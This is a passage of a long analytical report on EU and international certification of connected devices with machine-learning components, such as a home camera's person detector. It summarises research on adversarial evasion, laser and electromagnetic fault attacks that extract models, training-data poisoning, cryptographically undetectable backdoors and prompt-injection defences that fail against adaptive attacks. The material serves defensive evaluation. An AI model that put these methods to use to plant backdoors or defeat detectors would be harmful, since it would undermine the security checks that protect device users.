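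EUCC replaced it with EU law. The regulation that created the scheme entered into force on 27 February 2024, and certification bodies could start issuing certificates a year later. ENISA's *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025) reports the first two, which ANSSI issued at level "high" after evaluations by the SERMA Safety & Security laboratory. According to atsec, the old national schemes could no longer issue new certificates from the start of March 2026, which left EUCC as the only Common Criteria scheme with mutual recognition inside the EU.

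All 27 EU countries must accept an EUCC certificate at its full level. Recognition outside the EU is more complicated, because the international arrangement was built around national schemes, while EUCC also lets private firms issue certificates. In March 2025 the arrangement's management committee issued a document on how the two can coexist, and the Swedish certification body CSEC has written its own procedure based on it. The private certification body that atsec runs says it is licensed under these terms. A vendor that wants its certificate recognised in Japan should ask whether its certification body has such a licence as well as EUCC accreditation.

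Here is how three possible certificates for the camera would count:

| Certificate | In the EU | In other countries of the arrangement | For US national security systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL2 with flaw remediation, no profile | "Substantial" | Recognised in full | Not accepted |
| EAL4, no profile | "High" | Treated as EAL2 | Not accepted |
| Exact conformance to a collaborative profile | Depends on the profile's vulnerability analysis | Recognised in full | Accepted if NIAP has approved the profile |

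Companies outside the EU also need their certificates accepted within it. A Japanese rival's EAL2 certificate may satisfy a Swedish ministry that buys cameras under the arrangement, but it is not an EUCC certificate and has no special standing under EU product law unless the EU makes a separate agreement with Japan.

### Agreements between labels

The agreements between countries to recognize each other's consumer labels are newer and simpler. Singapore signed one with Finland in 2021, with Germany in 2022 and with South Korea in 2024. The Finnish label counts as level 3 of Singapore's four levels because an outside party inspects the product. The German label counts as level 2 because it relies on the vendor's declaration, which BSI checks for plausibility.

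A vendor with a German label can skip the paperwork for Singapore's level 2. A vendor whose camera has passed Singapore's level 4 gets the same German label as one that only made declarations. The German scheme has no counterpart to the level 4 penetration test, so the vendor gains nothing in Germany from having paid for it. Recognition extends only to the level both schemes share, as it does for an EAL4 certificate used abroad.

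Ten countries would need 45 bilateral agreements to recognize one another's labels. In 2025 Singapore and a group of partner countries launched the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative to bring national requirements closer together, which would make wider recognition possible. A shared label would help small vendors more than large ones, which can afford to apply everywhere. Like the existing national labels, it would still not cover the detector.

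### What trade law asks of governments

Trade law constrains governments that refuse foreign certificates, mainly through the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The agreement lets a government set product rules for legitimate objectives, including national security. But the rules must not restrict trade more than the objective requires or treat imports worse than similar domestic products, and they should build on international standards where suitable ones exist.

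The agreement also covers testing. Governments must accept foreign test results "whenever possible", even if the foreign procedure differs from their own, provided they are satisfied that it gives equivalent assurance. This condition gives them considerable discretion. A country would have to justify repeating an EAL2 evaluation of the camera in its own laboratories, but it could fairly require an extra test of the detector, because the foreign laboratory never did one.

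The requirement to use international standards also helps less with AI than in other areas. Where no international standard describes how to test a detector against evasion attacks, each government can create its own test, and a vendor may have to pass several.

### Using a certificate as proof under the Cyber Resilience Act

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a product with a European cybersecurity certificate is presumed to meet the Act's requirements as far as the certificate covers them (the "presumption of conformity"). A certificate at level "substantial" or above can also spare the manufacturer the outside assessment it would otherwise need for those requirements, but only if the European Commission has named the scheme in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A vendor should therefore check which requirements the Commission has accepted EUCC for before paying for an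 evaluation.

The lowest EUCC level is "substantial", so in principle a vendor could use an EUCC certificate at EAL1 instead of an assessment by a notified body. EAL1 is a fairly low bar for a home security camera.

Much then depends on what the certificate covers. ENISA published a study in 2025 that compares the Act's requirements with the parts of a Common Criteria evaluation. Applied to the camera, such a comparison looks roughly like this:

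| The Act's requirement | Nearest part of a Common Criteria evaluation | What the vendor still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities | Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | Parts outside the boundary, and anything published since the evaluation |
| Secure default settings | A functional requirement on restrictive defaults | Defaults the security target doesn't mention |
| Control of access to the configuration | FMT_MTD.1, if the vendor includes the detection threshold | The threshold, if the vendor left it out |
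| Records of security-relevant activity | Functional requirements on audit records | Little, if the claims are complete |
| Minimal processing of personal data | No close match | Nearly everything |
| Handling of reported vulnerabilities | Flaw remediation | Free updates, and the support period of at least five years |
| Software bill of materials | The list of items under version control | A machine-readable list that includes outside components |

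The first and third rows matter most for the model. A vendor that left the detector out of the certification boundary gets no presumption of conformity for it and must assess it some other way. If the vendor does that assessment itself, no one outside the company has to examine the detector, even though the camera has both a certificate and a CE marking.

A comparison on paper also can't show how much extra work the gaps cause. Only trial evaluations of real products can, if the laboratory records which evidence it could reuse and what new evidence it had to collect. The amount will vary by product: a smart-card maker with an AVA_VAN.5 certificate probably has little left to do, while a camera maker has to add evidence about its phone app, cloud service and support period.

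### The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement

The AI Act applies a stricter test, but only to high-risk systems. Article 15 requires them to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity provisions cover both the backdoor and the patterned jacket, because they list attacks on training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

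Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a manufacturer with a certificate from a European cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirement to the extent that the certificate covers it, provided the EU has published a reference to the scheme in its Official Journal. Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, as shown in the declaration of conformity under that act, can also count as meeting the Article 15 requirement. The AI Act's recitals mention this second route too.

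If the camera's vendor adds face recognition, the product probably becomes high-risk, and the AI Act's assessment procedure then normally governs the whole product. Important and critical products are an exception. If the AI Act would let the vendor assess itself, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure still applies to the cybersecurity part, so that vendors can't use the AI Act to avoid a check. The shortcut covers only cybersecurity, so the vendor must separately show that the face recognition is accurate, including in low light.

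An EUCC certificate supports a presumption of conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act, and compliance with that Act supports compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act. If the certificate covers only logins, encryption and updates, a hurried assessor could accept a product as protected against data poisoning when no one had examined its training data. The law contains two safeguards against this. The certificate counts only for what it covers, and the manufacturer's risk assessment should address attacks specific to AI. Both safeguards depend on someone checking whether the security target covers the AI model.

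Harmonised standards would be a third way, but the first of them, EN 18286, doesn't help here because it covers how a provider should run its quality management system. The EU cited it in its Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that a provider that applies the standard gets the presumption of conformity with Article 17, the article on quality management. The provider would still have to prove resistance to evasion attacks separately.

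The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. For the uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A camera with face recognition falls under the first date, which is nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. Its vendor has to prepare for both laws at once, so it makes sense to write one risk assessment that serves both.

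### The proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, the legal basis for EUCC. The explanatory memorandum in *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (European Commission, 2026) describes the implementation of the certification framework as "stalled". EUCC is the only scheme the EU has adopted under that framework.

Certification would stay voluntary. The new text would set twelve months as the normal time for developing a scheme and would make certificates a more general way of showing compliance with EU law, as European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* summarises it. Several less prominent articles bear on whether certification is fair:

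- Certification bodies and laboratories would have to tell others doing similar work on the same product about negative results. A vendor whose camera failed in one country would find it harder to try its luck in another without mentioning it.
- Vendors could complain about a refusal to issue or recognise a certificate, and then go to court.
- A body already accredited for the Cyber Resilience Act could reuse that evidence, which might bring more laboratories into the market.
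- The EU could recognise foreign certificates through a Commission act as well as by agreement. An agreement would require the other country to recognise European certificates in return.

The industry association DIGITALEUROPE approves of the general direction. In *Fixing certification supply chains and critical entities* (2026), it asks for schemes to stay voluntary, count as evidence of compliance and use mature international standards. It also wants any technical extensions to a scheme to avoid "national overlays or market access barriers". This is close to the second test of a level playing field, that one evaluation should give access to several markets.

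The memorandum's budget lists six schemes that the Commission expects to have running by 2033, none of them for AI components. The six are EUCC and schemes for digital identity wallets, managed security services, cloud services, 5G and the "cyber posture" of whole organisations.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree before any of this becomes law. Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* describes the Council's progress report of 22 May 2026, in which governments asked for clearer methods of identifying risky suppliers and some questioned whether the EU had the power to act. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of December, was hoping for a political agreement by then. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that the Commission's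 scrutiny board gave the impact assessment a negative opinion before giving it a positive one with reservations.

### Excluding suppliers by country of origin

The proposal's supply-chain provisions caused most of the trouble. The January text would let the Commission designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern. The Commission would consider whether the country's laws force companies to report software vulnerabilities to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, whether independent courts can correct abuses, and whether attackers operate from there unhindered. Suppliers established in a designated country, or controlled from it, would become "high-risk suppliers".

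Operators in critical sectors, not only telecoms, could have to remove high-risk suppliers' components from their most important systems. Mobile network operators would have 36 months to do so after the Commission publishes its list of suppliers, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). High-risk suppliers could not help write European cybersecurity standards, run an accredited laboratory or apply for a European cybersecurity certificate, and authorities would have to withdraw any certificates these suppliers already held.

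This would change what a certificate means, because certification bodies have until now judged a product and the processes behind it, regardless of the owner's nationality. Under the January text, the same laboratory could test two cameras with identical hardware, software and detectors, and only one could get a certificate. Improving the camera wouldn't help the excluded vendor, which could ask the Commission to reconsider its status only if its ownership, control or place of establishment had changed. The vendor could ask for an exemption from the bans on critical systems and public contracts, but the article on exemptions doesn't mention certificates.

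Supporters have a serious argument, and it is strongest for connected devices. A laboratory evaluation can't show what the vendor will change in later updates. A government with power over a camera maker could order it to ship a validly signed model that ignores certain people, and no assurance level tests for that. The Commission, quoted by TechInformed, describes this kind of danger as "strategic risks of undue foreign interference and critical dependencies".

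The Commission also argues for mandatory rules on grounds of fair competition. Since 2020 it has recommended measures against risky suppliers of 5G equipment, but member states have applied them unevenly. In TelecomTV's *EC to crack down on ‘high-risk suppliers’*, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen argues that mandatory rules would "ensure a level-playing field" across the EU. The phrase refers to network operators in different member states, not to the suppliers.

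China objects to the EU's proposed laws on many grounds. Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, reports that China told the WTO's services council in June that "non-technical risks" were an arbitrary basis for excluding companies. Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026) quotes a trade promotion body that wants rules based on technology neutrality and performance. China has an obvious interest in this, and its own procurement rules hardly favour foreign suppliers. But the demand for rules based on performance is fair, since that is more or less what certification originally promised.

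The two approaches can diverge widely, as they have for solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. Spain's certification body, Centro Criptológico Nacional, certified software for Huawei's SUN2000HA product at EAL3 with flaw remediation, after an evaluation by the laboratory DEKRA. The certificate is valid until September 2027. In April 2026 the Commission stopped EU money going to energy projects that use inverters from high-risk countries, according to PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026). In September it refused to delay the phase-out of Chinese inverters, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026).

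The certificate and the ban don't contradict each other, because they concern different questions. But PV Tech's coverage shows why outsiders suspect protectionism. One expert it quotes, Erika Langerova, calls the ban basic risk management, while the head of the European solar manufacturers' association welcomes its potential to revitalise manufacturing in Europe. The ban could serve both purposes, so its motive is hard to judge from outside.

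A test under trade law would be whether a milder measure could achieve the same goal. The January text lists some, including on-device processing, separate network segments, switching off remote access and independent audits. These might be enough for an inverter or a camera that never needs to contact its maker. They probably aren't enough for a product that depends on frequent updates from its maker, such as a camera whose AI model changes every few months, since each update is a new chance to do harm. A government can also invoke security exceptions in the trade agreements, although a WTO panel held in 2019 that such claims are open to review.

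The EU would not be the first to restrict approvals for particular manufacturers. Since 2022 the United States has restricted new radio approvals for surveillance cameras from the Chinese makers Hikvision and Dahua.

The EU now appears to have abandoned the country-based version. A draft report in the European Parliament had already proposed targeting individual suppliers, according to pv magazine's *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). In late November, Politico reported that the member states had dropped the designation of countries. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek account of the Politico article, notes that the Netherlands had urged the EU to consider possible retaliation. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, the Chinese chamber of commerce in the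 EU welcomed the change, while the Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis said that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

Regulators would keep the power to ban individual companies' equipment, so Huawei and others remain exposed. The January text already included that power for exceptional cases where one company poses a significant risk to at least three member states, and it carries the same ban on certificates. Unless the negotiators change that too, a supplier could still lose its certificate for reasons unrelated to the product. Judging companies individually is fairer than judging them by country, provided each company sees the evidence against it. The January text gives suppliers a right to be heard, but only on findings about who owns and controls them. In *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE supports the supply-chain rules in principle and asks for a clearer,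 more predictable procedure.

The ban has a gap for AI components that its drafters may not have intended. It covers whoever applies for or holds the certificate, and the text on certificates doesn't mention the origin of components. If a European company licensed a person detector from a high-risk supplier and built it into its own camera, it could still apply for a certificate, although the supplier couldn't get one for the same detector under its own name.

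## Testing the machine-learning component of a device

A certificate can count as evidence about the camera's detector only if the laboratory knows how to examine detectors. Part of that work is ordinary security testing, which laboratories already do well. The rest is testing for attacks that work even when every file on the camera is genuine. Researchers have some partial proofs of safety against these attacks, but one theorem rules out a complete test.

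The same division appears in ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which agencies from 18 other countries co-signed. An AI system has all the weaknesses of ordinary IT and is also vulnerable to poisoning, extraction and evasion.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Ordinary requirement that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Swaps the model file or raises the threshold | Access control, protected configuration |
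| Forged update | Sends a model that the vendor never signed | Signature check on updates |
| File theft | Copies the model from the memory chip | Firmware encryption, resistance to physical attack |
| Evasion | Shows the lens an altered scene | None |
| Poisoned data | Slips doctored pictures into the training set | None |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour in the model before release | None |
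| Extraction | Rebuilds the model from its answers | None |
| Hidden instructions | Puts commands into something a language model reads | None |

A laboratory can test for replacement, forged updates and file theft with the same methods it uses on any firmware. It changes one byte of the model file and checks that the camera refuses to load it. It sends an update signed with the wrong key. It also tries to install last year's genuine model, whose weaknesses a burglar may already know. Each test has a clear pass or fail.

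### Attacks that leave every file genuine

In an evasion attack, an attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would lower the score for the right answer, then shift every pixel in that direction and repeat. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, ran 40 such steps against a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. They limited the change in each colour value to 8/255 of its range, which a person would barely notice. The network's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 0.42%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

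A burglar can't edit the camera's pixels, so they have to wear or carry a printed pattern that works at different distances and on cloth that folds. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues evaded the person detector YOLOv2 57% of the time with a printed shirt, compared with 74% when they added the pattern digitally. The patterned jacket is therefore a realistic but unreliable threat.

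Extraction means rebuilding the model from its answers. Hector and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered the 100,000 parameters of a two-layer network almost perfectly, using about three million queries and no access to the hardware. Nobody had scaled that method to deeper networks. An attacker who owns the device can do better by also measuring the chip as it works. An abstract from IACR (2024), the cryptologic research association, describes measurements that split a network into simpler parts that the attacker solves one by one. The researchers tested this method on a microcontroller, using networks that included one with 1.7 million parameters. Besides the measurements, the attacker needs only the model's final answer, so even a camera that only buzzes or stays silent could have its model extracted.

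An attacker can poison a model's training data to make a detector worse in general or to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poison a backdoor needs. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A person detector may behave differently, but a vendor shouldn't assume that having millions of training pictures protects it if a few hundred came from an unknown source.

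Hidden instructions matter only if the product contains a language model. The camera in the example doesn't, but a version that describes visitors in words might. A visitor could then hold up a sign telling the camera to report an empty doorstep. ANSSI calls this indirect prompt injection and warns that it is especially serious when the model can act on other systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against hidden instructions and similar manipulation, tuning their attacks to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority.

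### Faults in the chip that runs the model

Anyone who buys the camera can also attack the chip while the model is running. Much of the early work on these attacks comes from CEA-Leti, a French public research institute for electronics. CEA's *Tighter AI requirements call for new safety and security assessment tools* presents it as groundwork for certification.

Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, assumed an evaluator with full knowledge of the model. They milled open the packaging of a common type of microcontroller and aimed an infrared laser at its memory. Firing the laser as the chip read a parameter forced one chosen bit to 1 for that reading only. The stored file never changed, so it would still have passed a signature check.

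The target was a small network of 620 parameters that recognised handwritten digits. The researchers first simulated the attack to find the bits that mattered most, then fired the laser only when the chip read those bits. Forcing five bits, 0.1% of the total, cut accuracy from 92% to 39%, and forcing ten cut it to 25%. The simulation had predicted nearly the same results, which suggests that a laboratory could do most of the search on a computer and use the laser only briefly. The researchers added a signal to the program that told the laser when to fire, whereas a real attacker would have to work out the timing.

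Hector and colleagues used the same kind of fault to steal a model. Their attack forces one bit of a parameter to 1 and runs the model on a chosen picture. If the answer changes, the bit was 0; otherwise, it was already 1 or did not affect the answer for that picture. Pictures that the model classifies with low confidence work best, because a small disturbance then shows up in the scores.

In simulation, the researchers used 1,500 crafted pictures to recover about 90% of the most significant bits of a network's roughly 89,000 parameters. They used these bits and 8% of the original training data to train a copy that agreed with the original on 86% of test pictures. Evasion pictures made using the copy then cut the original's accuracy to 1.8%, almost as low as an attack with full knowledge of the network did. On a real chip, the researchers recovered 90% of the most significant bits of a much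 smaller network in three hours.

This matters for the points that evaluators give an attack. Suppose the laboratory counts an expert (6 points), a bespoke laser bench (7) and three weeks of work (4). The total is 17, so the camera passes at AVA_VAN.3 despite the weakness. But the attacker has to do this to only one camera. They can then use the copy to design a pattern that may fool every camera with the same model, and the person wearing the pattern on a jacket needs no skill.

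Cheaper equipment can also cause faults. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) stored four image classifiers on a memory chip and disturbed it with a low-cost generator of electromagnetic pulses. A single fault almost completely destroyed the accuracy of models with floating-point parameters because it corrupted the exponents. Models with integer parameters lost less accuracy, and a large one in 8-bit form kept an accuracy of about 70%. Vendors often train a model in one format and ship it in another, so a laboratory needs to test the version that ships.

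An attacker can also use a fault to trigger a backdoor. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers that behave normally until a disturbance in the calculation triggers the backdoor. An electromagnetic pulse or a dip in the power supply could produce this disturbance on a common microcontroller. The attack evaded representative detection methods, which assume that the trigger is in the image. The researchers could adapt those methods to detect it only by making strong assumptions about which fault the attacker would use.

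Some defences barely reduce accuracy. Hector and colleagues multiplied part of the model's internal results by random factors between 0.9 and 1, which lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and stopped the simple version of their attack. An attacker could average out the randomness, but would need at least 1,000 runs per picture, each with its own fault.

### What a clean test record proves

Conventional software follows written instructions, so a tester can read them and choose cases that exercise each branch. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, points out that the behaviour of a learned component is determined by data instead. Testers mostly have to sample that behaviour, and there are statistical limits to what a sample can show.

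Suppose the detector misses a visitor with probability *p*, and the laboratory films *n* visitors. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no miss at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If the detector misses none of 300 visitors, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 visitors without a miss. The trials also have to resemble the doorsteps where people will use the camera, and 3,000 frames of one colleague in one corridor are closer to one trial than to 3,000 independent ones.

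The bound is useful for the rainy night but of little use against a burglar, because it describes the average over scenes that the laboratory drew at random. If the detector fails on one scene in a billion, it will almost certainly pass a test with 3,000 visitors, and it should. But a burglar who has found one of the failing scenes can reproduce it on every visit, so for that burglar the failure rate is 100%. The network that Hector and colleagues attacked had an accuracy of 79.4% on ordinary pictures and 0.42% on chosen ones.

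Running more random trials doesn't show whether a model can withstand deliberate attacks. The laboratory has to attack the model and report which methods it used, what it knew about the model and how large a change to the input it allowed. The results of Nasr and colleagues are a reason not to rely on attacks that someone else designed for another product. If a good attempt fails, the result has the same limits as a pass in a fixed-time evaluation.

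### Proving robustness within a radius

Some methods replace the attempt with a proof. The best known for large networks is randomised smoothing, which certifies a modified version of the detector. The modified version makes many copies of each image and adds random noise to every value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It runs the original model on all the copies and returns the most common answer. Let *pA* be the probability of that answer on a noisy copy and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no change to the image shorter than *R* can alter the result:

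*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Φ gives the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

A change of length *d* shifts the noisy copies by *d*/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the leading answer's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + *d*/σ). Setting these two probabilities equal and solving for *d* gives the formula for *R*.

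For image values between 0 and 1, with σ = 0.25, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, *R* = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a total change of length √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The proof therefore doesn't cover changes as large as those that brought the network down to 0.42%.

Running more noisy copies widens the radius only slowly, because the laboratory can only estimate *pA* and the 3/*n* bound applies again. If all 100,000 copies give the same answer, the laboratory can be 95% confident that *pA* is at least 0.99997, which gives a radius of about 1.0. Reaching 1.74 would take nearly two trillion copies, all giving the same answer. Each copy requires a full run of the model, and at the 150 milliseconds that Hector and colleagues measured for a small network on a slow chip, 100,000 runs take more than four hours for one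 picture. Stronger noise also widens the radius, but it obscures the visitor in the picture.

The jacket is further out of range. If it fills 100 of the image's 1,024 pixels and shifts all 300 of their colour values by 0.5, the change has a Euclidean length of about 8.7.

Later work has improved how well models cope with noisy copies. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. By 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise first. Cohen and colleagues showed that the formula itself can't be improved, because *pA* and *pB* alone can't justify a larger radius. In 2026 such a proof can still support a narrow claim, for example that slight sensor noise won't change the detector's answer. A vendor offering such a proof should state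 the radius beside it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a laboratory can miss a backdoor even if it tries many triggers or studies the model's parameters.

Their first construction works on any model and uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The malicious trainer adds a step to the honest model that treats the faintest details of the input picture as a signature on the rest of it. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise, it gives the honest model's answer. With the key, the trainer can turn any picture into a trigger by adjusting details too faint for people to see.

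To notice any difference, a tester who can only run the model would have to submit a picture with a valid signature, which would mean forging one. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Seeing a few triggers doesn't help the tester, because old signatures don't reveal how to make new ones. A laboratory that has the model file might still notice the signature check inside it.

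The second construction stays hidden even from someone who can read the architecture, the parameters and the training data. The trainer uses the prescribed method, learning over random features, on the prescribed data and controls only the random numbers. The method draws many random directions, measures how each picture lines up with them and trains a final layer on the measurements. An honest trainer draws the directions from a bell curve, while a malicious one uses a distribution that looks the same but bunches into thin layers along one secret direction. Adding a faint pattern along that direction to a picture reverses almost every measurement, which flips the model's answer.

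A tester would have to distinguish the layered distribution from the honest one to detect this. That task is a version of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations whose results contain small errors. Cryptographers believe LWE is hard because solving it would solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

This result covers one family of training methods, and modern person detectors aren't trained that way. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. No one has shown that a camera's detector could hide a backdoor equally well, but a laboratory can't rule that out.

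An outsider who only tampers with the training data has a harder time hiding a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor can't have cryptographic protection against detection if its secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attack works only if training can learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too.

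Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two triggers that each depended on a secret key. With a simple key, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. With a key that turned the problem into a relative of learning with errors (LWE), both stayed at chance.

The theorem has limits that matter to a laboratory. It does not cover poisoned pictures that an attacker has optimised against a secret key. It also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger. Investigators might have some after a burglary is caught on film, but nobody has any before a camera goes on sale.

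Whether a test can find a backdoor therefore depends on who planted it. An outsider who mislabelled some training pictures leaves a backdoor that follows a rule others can learn. A supplier who trained the model could leave one that no practical test of the finished product would reveal. The only useful evidence would then be about how the supplier trained the model, so the origin of a licensed detector is a security question even when the laboratory has every file.

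### Whether the 2026 lattice results change the proof

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, based on work by an unreleased version of its model Claude. One describes a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods on some of these problems when they are large enough. The second construction depends on lattices, so a fast enough attack on lattice problems could let a laboratory detect it.

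But the new attack applies to a different family of lattices. Practical encryption standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys smaller and calculations faster, and the attack exploits those patterns. The LWE problem behind the backdoor proof uses unstructured lattices. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, Anthropic found no new attack on unstructured lattices, and a review group of cryptographers judged that other results in the release strengthen the theoretical basis for these lattices. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports the same from Anthropic, which now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones.

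The attack is far from practical, even against structured lattices. The review group, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the current standards. Vaikuntanathan, one of the four people who proved the backdoor result, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more".

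IT-Administrator also mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's recent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. These attacks also target structured lattices and are only slightly faster than exponential methods.

The signature construction is even safer. A malicious trainer using a signature standard based on structured lattices would have slightly more reason to worry than before, but could switch to hash-based signatures, which don't involve lattices.

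Both proofs rest on assumptions. Nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard, and the review group expects the new attack to improve. If someone found a fast method for solving problems on unstructured lattices, laboratories would probably gain a way to detect the second kind of backdoor, and cryptographers would lose one of their main defences against quantum computers.

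## Reading a certificate for AI software: Huawei's MindSpore

A laboratory has twice tested AI software against evasion attacks under the Common Criteria. The software was MindSpore, Huawei's open-source deep-learning framework for training and running neural networks. *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) and *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024) summarise the two evaluations for the Dutch certification bodies.

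| | MindSpore 1.2 | MindSpore 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate date | 4 April 2022 | 15 April 2024 |
| Level | EAL2 with flaw remediation | EAL4 with flaw remediation |
| Certification body | TÜV Rheinland Nederland | TrustCB |
| Laboratory | SGS Brightsight, Delft | SGS Brightsight, Delft |
| Sponsor | Huawei | Huawei |
| Protection profile | None | None |
| Penetration testing | Six weeks | Six weeks |

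The 2024 certificate looks much stronger than the 2022 one, but it has no more formal standing outside Europe, because the international arrangement recognises both at EAL2.

### What is inside the boundary

MindSpore has three parts. The main package trains and runs models, MindArmour is a toolbox for attacking and defending them, and MindInsight displays training progress. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) lists all three as components of the certified product, but puts only two uses in scope: attacking an image classifier with MindArmour to see how easily it fails, and hardening the classifier by retraining it on pictures altered to fool it.

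The scope excludes ordinary model training and running a trained model in an application, which are the main reasons to use a framework. Huawei also lists MindInsight among the out-of-scope supporting tools, even though it appears in the list of components. The security target describes MindArmour's privacy functions over several pages, with diagrams, but sets no requirement for them, so a hurried reader could easily mistake them for tested features.

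Huawei names a single threat, an attacker who alters a picture so that it looks the same to a person but the model gets it wrong. The burglar's patterned jacket is an evasion attack too, but nobody would say that it looks the same as a plain one. Huawei also makes three assumptions:

- Attackers can't reach the data stored on the developer's computers or moving between them.
- The developer uses MindArmour properly, trains on trusted data and has the application check the format of its inputs.
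- The developer does not retrain the model while it is in use.

The assumption about trusted data excludes poisoning from the evaluation. The assumption about retraining would rule out a camera that learned from its owner's corrections after installation. A vendor could still retrain the detector in its own office and send out the result, but the certificate would cover neither the new model nor the old one, because the evaluation concerns attack and hardening in general, "not the individual models themselves".

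### Requirements that the vendor wrote

The Common Criteria catalogue had no requirement about fooling a model, so Huawei defined a new class called FAI, for "Artificial Intelligence". The standard allows this, and a product that does it is "Part 2 extended" instead of "Part 2 conformant". The class contains two requirements:

- FAI_DLA.1 requires the software to carry out a named attack on named types of network, under stated conditions, and to reduce the model's accuracy by a stated amount.
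- FAI_DLD.1 requires it to apply a named defence and to keep accuracy at a stated level.

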